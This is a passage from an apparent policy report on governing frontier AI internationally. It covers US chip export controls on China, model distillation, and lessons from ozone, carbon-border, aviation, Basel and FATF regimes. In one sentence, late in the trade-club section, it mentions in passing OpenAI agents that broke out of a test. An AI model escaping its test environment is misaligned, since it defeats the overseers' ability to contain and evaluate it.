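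Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so the American government also needs power over foreign factories. It gets this from the foreign direct product rule. If a factory abroad uses American technology, software or equipment to make a controlled item, it needs an American licence to sell the item to a restricted customer. Almost every advanced chip factory uses some American tools, so the rule covers nearly all of them. In December 2024 Washington extended it to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment, one of the changes covered in Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls.)

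### How the Netherlands and Japan joined

The October 2022 rules put American toolmakers at a disadvantage, because ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could still sell China much of the equipment that American companies could not. The US government reached an understanding with the Dutch and Japanese governments in January 2023. Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same in September for the better models of ASML's older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light.

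Chinese factories stocked up on chipmaking machines in the almost one year between the American rules and the Dutch ones. Deliveries continued even after the Dutch rules took effect, and in early 2024 nearly half of ASML's machine sales went to China. Only three countries had to agree, and they had only a few companies to control, but they still took long enough for China to prepare.

The Netherlands and Japan had their own security worries, but the United States also pressured them. ASML's best machines contain a light source made in San Diego. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over some lithography machines with any American content, unless the exporting country had an equivalent rule. The Dutch could write their own rule or be subject to the American one. The United States could not so easily force allies to adopt AI safety laws, which would govern the allies' own companies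 at home.

### Reversals from 2025 to 2026

American policy then changed direction several times.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden's Diffusion Rule requires licences for advanced chips in most of the world | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the 2023 rules | Tighter |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration drops the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
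| July–August 2025 | H20 sales resume, and Nvidia agrees to give the government 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| January 2026 | China can apply for the more powerful H200, case by case | Looser |
| May 2026 | Officials confirm that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences | Tighter |
| November 2026 | New limits on foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

The largest concession came in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed license applications for chips that score below 21,000 on the government's measure of processing performance. The main threshold under the 2023 rules was 4,800. Exports of a chip to China could not exceed half of its American sales or delay any American order. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and the Chinese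 buyer had to screen anyone who used them remotely.

By 11 May the bureau had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips requested for companies with Chinese ties, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the bureau's head pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

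Beijing then restricted imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000, and around 600,000 more were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them in. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, even though they were short of computing power. Plans to reward good behaviour with chips rarely consider that the other government might not want them.

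Chinese companies could also use better chips without importing them. A 2023 rule required licences for sales to their subsidiaries abroad, but the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule made it unclear whether that requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026 officials confirmed that it did, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. By then, Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia may have bought some of Nvidia's best chips, according to Quartz (2026). Others rented computing power from foreign-owned data centres.

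On 16 November the government restricted chip sales to such data centres. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that it also began to require licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a higher risk that buyers would pass chips on. Singapore was one of the first seven signatories of Pax Silica, the US-led coalition, but sales there still need licences. On 20 November Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

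Enforcement remains the weak point. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls rely on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when someone moves it through a third country, and stop outsiders from renting it. The controls don't give officials these abilities.

### Chinese chips and compute

The embargo has worked best on lithography. Without ASML's newest machines, Chinese factories have to print the finest patterns in several passes on older ones, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, calls this kind of manufacturing China's main bottleneck. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but commercial use is probably years away.

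China is still making many more AI chips than it used to. In 2025 Chinese companies supplied nearly 41% of China's AI chip market, where Nvidia had held at least 90% before 2023. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and Cambricon, another Chinese company, planned to make 500,000 of its own. By the manufacturers' specifications, an H200 performs about twice as many low-precision calculations per second as a 950PR. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would therefore provide about 1.6 times the computing speed of all the 950PRs Huawei planned to make that year.

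Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the world's AI compute has gone to China since 2022. This is consistent with export controls limiting China's supply, but money also explains part of the small share. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, less than a tenth of what the biggest American technology companies plan to spend in 2026 alone. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip ban and not money, but DeepSeek was backed by a rich hedge fund, and many Chinese start-ups have no such backer.

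The controls have also pushed China to build the industry they were meant to hold back. Chan expects them to slow Chinese AI in the near term but perhaps to speed up Chinese chipmaking later. In an earlier example from Merton, European competitors gained after the United States restricted satellite exports in 1999 to keep the technology from China, and the American share of the commercial market fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005.

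### A gap of three months, or six

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the difference in compute would suggest. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best model anyone can download, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The gap looks wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI estimated in October that open models were six to seven months behind.

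The gap between the laboratories themselves could be larger or smaller than either figure. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, which would make it larger. Some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, are not open, and the best of these may be ahead of Kimi, which would make the gap smaller.

Chinese developers have made up for scarce chips partly through efficiency. Many of their models use only a small part of the network for each word they process and store numbers with fewer digits to save memory. A follower can also skip experiments that the leader has already shown to be dead ends.

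A three-month lead allows eight weeks of testing before release, but not a long pause. If the controls account for one or two months of that lead, they may make the testing possible, but nobody knows how far behind Chinese developers would be without the controls.

### Learning from a rival's answers

The American government offers distillation as another explanation for how China keeps up. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web. To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it a huge number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer needs only an account with the company that runs the stronger model, not its weights.

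An American official told Reuters in November that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials have defended it as a standard technique. Chan takes the distillation campaigns seriously but argues that they can improve a model only so much, and that Chinese developers have published real innovations of their own. Chan's account seems more likely. American researchers read and use DeepSeek's papers on saving memory, for instance.

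If Washington is right about distillation, chips are the wrong chokepoint, or at least not the only one. American companies could widen their lead by detecting more of the accounts that Chinese developers use. But they make money by selling their models' answers, so they can't withhold them the way ASML withholds a machine. A Chinese company that relied heavily on distillation would also find it hard to overtake the model it was copying.

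A government that tries to control the models themselves faces a similar difficulty. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. Encryption methods spread anyway through academic papers and free software, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions, as *Sovereign by necessity?* recounts. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The rule could have made a company guard its weights, but it could not have restricted access to Kimi, whose weights are on the internet.

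### Slowing China or getting it to adopt safety rules

A delay gives the coalition time, but a Chinese model that arrives three months late can be just as unsafe. No American chip rule has yet required a Chinese buyer to make its models safer. The conditions on H200 sales cover supply, testing of the chip and who may use it, but not testing of the models trained on it. The chip controls therefore provide almost no evidence about whether China would accept safety rules in exchange for access.

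Older supplier clubs provide a little more evidence. After 1974 most suppliers stopped nuclear trade with India, which went on to build its own reactors and bombs. In 2008, 34 years later, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its ban, and India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors. India kept its weapons and did not open the other eight reactors to inspection.

China once accepted a supplier club's rules under pressure. In 1991 the United States blocked sales of satellites and fast computers to China because of its missile trade with Pakistan. Within a year China promised to follow the missile regime's guidelines, and Washington lifted the ban. In 1993 it imposed new sanctions after concluding that China had sent Pakistan missile parts anyway. China later wrote missile export controls into its own law but has never joined the regime. This is the most encouraging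 precedent for the chip plans, but China was far weaker then, and limiting missile exports was a smaller sacrifice than limiting its own AI would be.

Events in 2027 could show how much the controls delay Chinese AI. Several Chinese companies have received about 10,000 H200s each, and others have none. If the first group's models improve faster than those of similar companies without the chips, a shortage of compute was holding Chinese companies back. If the new limits on foreign data centres take effect and Chinese models stay three months behind, the controls probably matter less than their supporters think.

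To find out whether offering chips can secure compliance, the Commerce Department could require, as a condition of Tencent's next H200 licence, that outside experts test the models Tencent trains on the chips and publish the results. It would have to do so soon, because the offer loses value as Huawei's chips improve. Beijing would probably refuse, since it is already turning away H200s that come without that condition.

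## Whether trade and climate clubs made outsiders comply

A coalition with no vital technology to withhold can still pressure outsiders that want to sell to its members. In 1987 about two dozen countries agreed to restrict trade with states that did not limit chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, and every country eventually joined them. But when the EU tried in 2012 to make foreign airlines pay for their carbon emissions, it backed down before the first payment was due. These and three other clubs suggest which AI rules might spread through trade.

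### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Its founders included the United States, Japan, the Soviet Union and most of Western Europe. They agreed to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level and halve it by 1998. The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 states with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so it could not start as a club of minor users.

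In 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol stopped importing CFCs from non-members, and they later banned imports of goods containing them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Non-members could avoid the bans by submitting data showing that they met the treaty's limits. According to Brack, a British policy researcher, the negotiators later disagreed about the bans' main purpose. Some had wanted to attract members, while others had wanted to stop factories from moving to countries without limits.

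The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Restrictions on trade with non-parties* records that members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 they concluded that such a ban was not feasible, because the finished board contains nothing a customs laboratory could find.

China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. Both expected millions of households to buy their first refrigerator and did not want to pay for a problem that rich countries had caused. In London in 1990, the members agreed to end CFC use by 2000 and created a Multilateral Fund to help poorer countries switch, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Poorer members also got extra time to phase out CFCs. The fund had $160 million for its first three years, with up to $80 million more if countries such as China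 and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Payments can't explain every new member. South Korea, which exported cars and electronics, also joined in 1992 and had more reason to fear the trade ban. Compliance was also getting cheaper. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised in 1988 to stop making them and expected to sell the replacements.

Brack's *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* concludes that the trade rules did a lot to attract members. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* credits both the ban and the aid. Nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the two, because the ban, the fund and the substitutes arrived within a few years of one another and affected almost every country.

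Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman get closer to a test by studying trade agreements signed after 1987, some of which require the partners to control ozone-depleting substances. New trade agreements tended to raise countries' use of these substances relative to their targets, but ozone clauses cancelled the increase. This is good evidence that linking controls to trade can change countries' behaviour, though it doesn't measure the effect of the original ban.

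A trade ban has worked less well for hazardous waste. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023) discusses both the Basel Convention and the Montreal Protocol as treaties that restrict trade with outsiders to attract members and prevent free-riding. But the Basel Convention lets members make separate waste agreements with outsiders. The United States has several of these and has never ratified the convention. An AI club that allowed similar agreements would give large outsiders little reason to join.

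### The Information Technology Agreement

The Information Technology Agreement abolished tariffs on goods such as computers, chips and telephones without penalising anyone who stayed out. Twenty-nine governments, including the United States, Japan and the EU's members, concluded it in Singapore in December 1996. The WTO's *Ministerial Declaration on Trade in Information Technology Products* (1996) put their share of world trade in these goods at "well over 80 per cent".

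Under World Trade Organization rules, a member that cuts a tariff this way must normally offer the same rate to all other members. An outsider could therefore sell its computers to Americans without paying a tariff and still tax American computers. According to a presentation to APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic group, the founders limited this free-riding by agreeing that nobody had to cut tariffs until participants covered about 90% of the trade.

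More governments joined in early 1997, bringing the share of trade covered past 90%, and the first cuts followed in July. A speaker in Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (1997), said that industry had driven the agreement. The WTO's *Information Technology Agreement* lists 82 participants with about 97% of the trade. ITIF's *A Welcome Expansion of the Information Technology Agreement Has Arrived* (2016) reports that more than 50 of them agreed in 2015 to add 201 products, worth over $1.3 trillion a year, and that the expansion took effect in July 2016.

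Outsiders to the Information Technology Agreement who already had free access to members' markets still had a reason to join, because cheap imported components help a country's own factories. Some also joined under unrelated pressure. China, for example, promised to sign as part of its terms for joining the WTO. India joined the agreement in 1997 but refused the 2015 expansion, and its officials blamed the original agreement for damaging Indian electronics companies.

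The effect on trade is also uncertain. Exports of the covered goods more than doubled between 1994 and 2003, while all exports grew by 75%, but the difference may be due to the many people buying their first computers and mobile phones in those years. The 90% rule got the founders to act but gave outsiders no reason to follow, and the agreement would probably have stayed smaller if abolishing the tariffs had hurt most members.

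### Charging foreign airlines for carbon

From January 2012 the EU required airlines to hold permits for the carbon they emitted on any flight to or from its airports. An Air China plane flying from Beijing to Paris needed permits for the whole route, including the part over China. The EU gave airlines most of the permits free. Sandbag's *Aviation and the EU ETS* (2016) calculates that the scheme cost Ryanair, which flies mostly within Europe, €0.13 per passenger. Long flights cost more, but the Chinese airlines' association estimated its members' total cost for the first year at only about 800 million yuan, or $125 million.

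North American airlines had challenged the scheme, but the EU's highest court upheld it in December 2011. The ruling intensified the opposition, according to the law firm HFW (2013). China and India ordered their airlines not to comply.

In February 2012 a group that included China, India, Russia, Japan, Brazil and the United States met in Moscow to plan a response. Their list of possible countermeasures included a complaint to the WTO and new charges on European airlines, according to FIIA's *The Conflict over Aviation Emissions*. Russia suggested that it might stop European airlines from flying over Siberia, FlightGlobal reported. China held up Airbus orders that the company valued at about $12 billion, nearly a hundred times Chinese airlines' bill.

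On 12 November the European Commission proposed "stopping the clock for one year" on emissions trading for flights to and from other continents. Connie Hedegaard, the climate commissioner, attributed this to progress in talks on a global scheme at the UN's aviation body, according to the BBC's *EU suspends extension of plane emissions trading rules*. Three days earlier, a Commission aviation official had told Asian airlines that the EU recognised "the strength of the opposition", according to AIN's *Europe Halts International ETS Implementation* (2012).

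The threats were probably the main reason for the suspension, and the UN talks let the EU retreat with dignity. The campaign group Transport & Environment (2012) noted that China, India and Brazil were also resisting a global charge at the UN. Two weeks after the suspension, President Obama signed a law that let the American government forbid airlines to comply.

The EU promised to bring the charge back if the talks failed, but has never restored the original version. In 2016 the UN body adopted a weaker scheme, in which airlines pay to offset growth in their emissions. The scheme becomes compulsory only in 2027. The EU's threat may have hastened the agreement, since governments had already discussed aviation emissions at the UN body for almost two decades.

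Some foreign airlines, including Korean Air and FedEx, complied with the full original scheme anyway, according to Sandbag. Companies could tolerate the charge, so the EU's mistake was to provoke a dispute with their governments over who may tax a flight outside Europe.

### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU's newer carbon charge, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), applies to imported steel, iron, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. Importers owe the charge on goods that have arrived since January 2026, but they will not start paying until 2027. The charge starts low and will rise to its full level in 2034, as the EU phases out free carbon permits for its own producers.

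An importer pays the EU's carbon price on the emissions from making the goods, minus any carbon price the producer has already paid. If the charge on a load of Turkish steel was €100 and the steelmaker had paid €40 in Türkiye, the importer would owe €60. Other governments can therefore charge their own carbon price and keep money that would otherwise go to the EU. India would keep €676 million a year, China €506 million and Brazil €143 million if each charged half the EU's price, according to Zero Carbon Analytics' *Carbon markets as a response to the EU CBAM*.

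*Carbon pricing beyond borders* (2026) tests whether countries more exposed to the EU's carbon border charge adopted carbon pricing sooner, using data on 163 countries from 2014 to 2025. Those that traded more of the covered goods with the EU announced more carbon pricing after 2019, when the Commission first previewed the charge. Each extra percentage point of exposure raised the chance of adopting a policy by about 2%. Poorer countries barely responded. Bruegel's *The European Union is exporting carbon pricing through trade* (2026) suggests this is probably because they lack the staff and money to run such a system.

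This is the best statistical evidence from any of the five clubs, but other explanations are possible. Some of the most exposed countries are neighbours that hope to join the EU and would have to adopt its carbon market anyway. The result covers announcements as well as working schemes, and a government can announce a carbon price too low to change what a steelmaker does.

PIK's *How the EU’s carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally* (2026) models the same incentive. With a European carbon price of $100 a tonne and no border charge, world emissions fall by 305 million tonnes a year. Adding the border charge raises the cut to 399 million tonnes by reducing leakage. If other countries can respond, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan adopt carbon prices and the cut reaches 691 million tonnes. China joins only if the price is below $20. But South Korea has had a carbon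 market since 2015, before the EU announced its border charge, so its carbon price doesn't confirm the model.

Evidence that the EU's carbon border charge (CBAM) changed policy in individual countries is mixed. *Safeguarding the EU's CBAM to strengthen global partnerships* (Pander Maat, Belton and Leturcq, 2026) reports that officials in Indonesia and Morocco openly name the charge as a reason for their carbon pricing laws. Türkiye set up a carbon market in 2025, but an expert quoted in an AFP report carried by Premium Beauty News said that schemes like it had been "in the making for many years". The EU charge probably made Türkiye act sooner. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, but it had started building that market long before the charge.

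India launched a carbon trading scheme in 2025, and its January 2026 trade deal with the EU lets importers deduct what Indian producers pay. Pander Maat and colleagues expect this to make almost no difference because the Indian price is so low. India uses most of its steel at home, so a high carbon price would make all its steel more expensive to save money on the small share that goes to Europe. A government can avoid this by taxing only exports, which keeps the revenue at home but does little to cut emissions from the rest of the industry.

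Opposition to the EU's carbon border charge (CBAM) has grown. On 25 September 2026 the WTO set up a panel to judge Russia's complaint against it (Garg, 2026, *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO*). The EU will take part and is confident that its rules are legal, according to *WTO establishes CBAM dispute panel at Russia’s request* (EUROMETAL, 2026).

In October, India agreed to more technical cooperation with the EU on carbon markets, according to Webindia123's *India-EU discuss carbon markets, CBAM implementation and technical cooperation* (2026). Ten days later, India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, warned in Berlin that countries shut out by one European regulation would respond with two of their own (Rai, *EU inviting disaster by imposing carbon tax on steel, says Goyal*, 2026). Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (2026) described the dispute over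 the EU's carbon tax as a danger for November's UN climate summit.

So far the EU has not retreated on CBAM, its carbon border levy, as it did over aviation. The stakes are lower for most governments. *The EU's CBAM* (Dolphin and Ferrucci, 2026) estimates that the cost to any trading partner is at most 1.2% of its exports to the EU, though steel and aluminium producers face more. The legal design also helps, because the European importer owes the money and a foreign government such as China's can't order it not to pay.

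### How the G7's Climate Club lost its penalty

Olaf Scholz proposed a climate club in August 2021, when he was Germany's finance minister. His plan depended on common standards that would protect members' industries from competitors in countries with weaker climate policies, according to E&E News' *Germany’s Scholz pitches ‘climate club’ at G-7 summit*. The plan drew on Nordhaus's idea of a shared carbon price backed by a tariff on outsiders. Scholz took it to the G7 in 2022 as chancellor.

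The United States had no national carbon price and little prospect of one. The American think tank C2ES doubted that the members could agree on carbon pricing and noted that the penalty for outsiders was still unclear. Part of the wording at the June summit, according to Energy Monitor, seemed designed for a country that wanted to avoid both emissions trading and the EU's border charge.

By December 2022, the G7's plan for a climate club no longer included a penalty for outsiders. The G7's *Terms of Reference for the Climate Club* (2022) call the club "open, cooperative and inclusive" and say it aims to help countries carry out the Paris climate agreement. German Chancellor Olaf Scholz told reporters that the club was not meant to be a G7 initiative, according to PBS's *G7 establishes global club to fight climate change* (2022).

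The G7's Climate Club now has about 40 members and coordinates policy on industrial emissions. Researchers at RIFS (2022), a German sustainability institute, distinguish clubs like Nordhaus's from "pseudo" clubs that mainly share knowledge. The G7's club became a pseudo club. It could still be useful if members with their own border charges agreed on how to measure emissions. But its growth from seven countries to about 40 doesn't show that it influences outsiders, because they lose nothing by staying out and take on few obligations by joining.

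The EU kept its penalty because it could act without American consent, whereas Scholz needed the United States to agree. It may therefore be better to start with a single large market than with a club of several, even if the club would have more power once it acted.

### How frontier AI compares

These cases differ mainly in what officials have to measure, how much of the market the founders control, and what outsiders pay or receive for complying.

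| Club | What officials must check | Founders' weight | Cost of complying | Help for outsiders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | CFCs and goods containing them | Two-thirds of consumption needed to start | Fell as substitutes appeared | Fund and extra time | Every state joined |
| Information Technology Agreement | Tariffs on listed goods | About 90% of trade needed to start | Lost tariffs, but cheaper imports | Free market access, even for non-members | 82 participants |
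| EU aviation charge | Emissions from flights | The EU alone | Low | None to speak of | EU gave way |
| EU border charge | Emissions from factories abroad | The EU alone | Low for exports, high for a whole industry | Some technical help | More carbon pricing, often at low prices |
| Climate Club | Nothing binding | The G7 | Almost none | Advice and coordination | About 40 members |

Trade rules for AI would work best on a named model that a company sells. For example, a club could require an independent test report before a bank in a member country uses DeepSeek's latest model. If an importer has no reliable data on a factory's emissions, the EU bases its carbon border charge on a standard figure, which it can set high enough to make honest reporting worthwhile. An AI club could likewise treat a model without a test report as if it had failed the test.

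A ban on goods made with an untested model would be much harder to enforce, because the finished goods wouldn't show which model was used. The ozone treaty's members gave up on restricting imports of circuit boards made with ozone-depleting chemicals for the same reason. Trade rules also don't cover models that nobody sells, such as the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in July.

Cheating on AI rules would be harder to detect than cheating on CFCs. When emissions of one CFC rose unexpectedly after 2012, air measurements in South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China, two decades after China had joined the treaty. A secret training run releases no comparable trace into the air, although a very large one needs a lot of chips and electricity.

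Market share is a bigger obstacle. If an AI agreement copied the Information Technology Agreement and took effect once its members had 90% of the world's AI compute, it would need the United States, which has about 72% by Epoch AI's estimate. China has 10% and all other countries together have 18%, so the United States could reach the threshold either with China and countries holding another 8%, or with every country except China. A lower threshold would let a smaller group start but would leave more compute outside the rules.

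Losing access to a market also hurts some companies more than others. A Chinese developer with hundreds of millions of potential customers at home can give up sales in Canada more easily than a start-up in Singapore can. Moonshot lets anyone download its best model, so banning sales wouldn't keep that model out. Access rules would therefore probably work fastest on smaller developers that need foreign customers, and these rarely have the most dangerous models.

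Outsiders are more likely to accept rules on testing and incident reporting than limits on training, because testing and reporting cost them less. DuPont could stop making CFCs because it had something else to sell to the same customers. No developer has a safe substitute that would earn as much as a frontier model, so one that pauses loses the business. Outsiders might also comply only for the products they export, as a government can by taxing carbon only on steel bound for Europe. A developer could sell a carefully tested model in London and run a less restricted version at home, and an accident with the less restricted version could still harm Londoners.

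Paying poorer countries to comply looks promising. The ozone fund's first three years cost at most $240 million, and a similar sum could fund testing institutes in many states that have none. China took money from that fund, but paying it to accept AI rules would be harder, since it has even been turning away American chips. No coalition could offer the United States, the leading developer, a payment large enough to matter.

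A club of middle powers also has to expect the kind of opposition the EU faced over aviation, when the United States and China both resisted. Either country could keep out foreign inspectors or forbid its developers to cooperate with them. Following the example of the border charge, a club could more safely put the duty to comply on the hospital that uses a model or the cloud company that hosts it, because both are under the club's own law and a foreign government can't easily order them to disobey.

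## Whether financial clubs made outsiders comply

Two small clubs of financial officials have written rules that most countries have since put into law. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets standards for how much money banks should hold against losses. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards for stopping money laundering and terrorist financing. Neither can give orders to a state, but Brookings presents both as models for enforcing AI standards.

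### Basel's capital rules

The central-bank governors of the G10, a group of rich countries, set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt disrupted currency markets. According to BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, an early aim was to make sure no international bank escaped supervision. In the early 1980s, when Latin American governments struggled to repay their loans, members also began to worry that their banks had too little capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. But a country that demanded more capital than other countries did would put its banks at a disadvantage.

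American and British regulators broke the deadlock in January 1987, when they agreed on a joint standard and hinted that they might apply it to foreign banks in New York and London. Japan, whose banks were expanding fast with little capital, reached an agreement with them within months, and the whole committee agreed on a rule in 1988. The rule required banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk, by the end of 1992. A bank needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of ordinary business loans, which counted in full, and $4 million for the same amount of mortgages, which counted at half their value.

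The accord had no legal force. Each member wrote the rule into its own regulations, and its bank supervisors enforced it. Many countries outside the committee did the same. MFW4A, a partnership that promotes African finance, reports that in a 2015 survey of 100 non-member jurisdictions, 90 had adopted or were adopting at least part of Basel II, the 2004 version of the rules.

### Why outsiders copied the rules

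Of the world's 84 low- and lower-middle-income countries, only India and Indonesia have a seat on the Basel Committee. In *The Puzzle*, Jones (2020) asks why so many of the others adopt rules designed for giant international banks. Jones and other researchers studied 11 countries and regions, using interviews with more than 200 regulators, bankers and experts. They found that worry about financial risk was rarely the main reason.

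Some politicians wanted to attract foreign investors or turn their country into a financial centre. Banks that planned to expand abroad wanted foreign regulators to trust them, and local regulators wanted to keep up with their peers. Iran's central-bank governor promised to adopt the latest standards three days after sanctions were lifted in January 2016. American law adds a more direct incentive, because since 1991 a foreign bank has generally had to show that its home regulators supervise it properly before it can open a branch in the United States.

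This is good evidence that outsiders will adopt a club's rules to gain trust. A Kenyan company that wanted to sell medical AI to European hospitals might likewise ask its government for a testing system that Europeans recognised. A developer with a large home market, such as DeepSeek, needs foreign approval less.

Countries also choose which rules to adopt. Jones counted how many of the newer standards' 22 components each of 45 poorer countries was using in 2015. Nineteen used none, 21 used between one and nine, and five used between 10 and 13. The Global Economic Governance Programme's *Basel standards and developing countries* adds that regulators usually prefer the simpler methods to those that rely on a bank's own risk models.

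Under the 1988 Basel rule, a clerk could calculate a bank's required capital by hand, while Basel II can require more than 200 million calculations for a large bank. Basel II also let big banks use their own models to estimate their risks. Critics quoted by Jones say this contributed to the 2008 crisis. In 2017 the Basel Committee limited how far a bank's own model could reduce its capital requirement. An AI rule that lets developers design their own safety tests would need a similar limit, such as a common test that every AI model must pass.

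### Delays among the largest members

In 2009 the Basel Committee admitted China, India, Brazil, Russia and several other countries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A year later the enlarged committee agreed on Basel III, which was much stricter than Basel II. So adding members doesn't always weaken the rules, although the financial crisis had just shown governments how much damage weak rules could do.

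Members have been slow to apply the final part of Basel III, which they agreed on in 2017 and meant to introduce in 2022. American regulators proposed their version in 2023, and banks campaigned hard against it. In March 2026 the regulators replaced it with a new proposal, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). Bautzer and Wilkes's *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (2026) notes that the new version set no deadline. On 1 December the Federal Reserve was still preparing to finalise its rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

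Britain postponed its rules to January 2027, partly to see what the United States would do. The EU applied most of its rules from January 2025 but delayed the ones on trading, because it feared that European banks would lose business to American ones.

Members review one another's rules. In 2014 reviewers rated the EU's version of Basel III "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, but the committee could not penalize the EU. The BIS says many members improved their rules during these reviews. Peer pressure can evidently correct details, but it hasn't made the largest members meet a deadline.

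### How FATF puts pressure on a country

The G7 created FATF in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money, and it took on terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It now has 40 members, including China and Saudi Arabia, according to the Responsible AI Institute. Most other countries belong to regional bodies that have promised to follow its standards. FATF checks them in a process called mutual evaluation:

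1. Experts from other countries and international bodies study the country's laws, visit it and grade both the laws and how well they work.
2. A country with too many failing grades gets time to improve.
3. If it makes too little progress, FATF puts it on a public "grey list" and specifies what it must fix.
4. A country with more serious failings that does not cooperate can go on the "black list". FATF has called for countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea.

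Grey-listing carries no official sanctions, but it hurts countries through the way banks respond, as the political scientist Julia Morse explained in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center. Regulators require banks to identify their customers and check risky ones more closely, and they fine banks that don't. Standard Chartered, for example, had to pay $1.1 billion over money laundering and sanctions breaches. Banks often use a customer's country as a measure of risk, so grey-listing can make payments to that country slower and more expensive.

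Local banks then have a reason to ask their own government for stricter laws. In the Philippines, the companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad also campaigned for reform.

### Effects on laws and capital flows

In 2009 about 20 countries had strong laws against terrorist financing. FATF began its current listing process in 2010, and by 2015 more than 100 countries had such laws. Morse found that listed countries were eight times as likely to adopt one as unlisted countries. Almost all listed countries had one within five years of listing, compared with about a quarter of unlisted countries. Germany and Brazil, which FATF never listed, acted more slowly than many listed countries.

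Morse's article *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) argues that banks responded to the FATF list by moving money away from listed states. FATF often told these states exactly which laws to pass, so their compliance could partly reflect clear instructions rather than fear of losing money. But countries that relied more on cross-border banking complied faster, which supports Morse's explanation.

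Estimates of how much money countries lose from grey-listing vary widely. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF study, used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed. Grey-listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, so the study used machine learning to pick, from 2,842 variables, those that best predicted either capital inflows or grey-listing, then controlled for both sets.

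Kida and Paetzold found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average (95% confidence interval about 4.6% to 10.5%). They measured flows against quarterly GDP, so a country that produces $25 billion a quarter would receive about $1.9 billion less. Foreign direct investment accounted for 3.0 percentage points of the fall. The estimate runs from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after it. With one quarter on each side, the fall was 4.8% of GDP. The exact figure is rather uncertain because quarters with a grey-listing made up only 0.7% of the data.

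Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, found a smaller fall in inflows of 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. They tried to isolate the effect of the formal announcement by leaving out money that investors had already withdrawn because they expected it. After a country left the list, inflows recovered only 40–70% of the loss.

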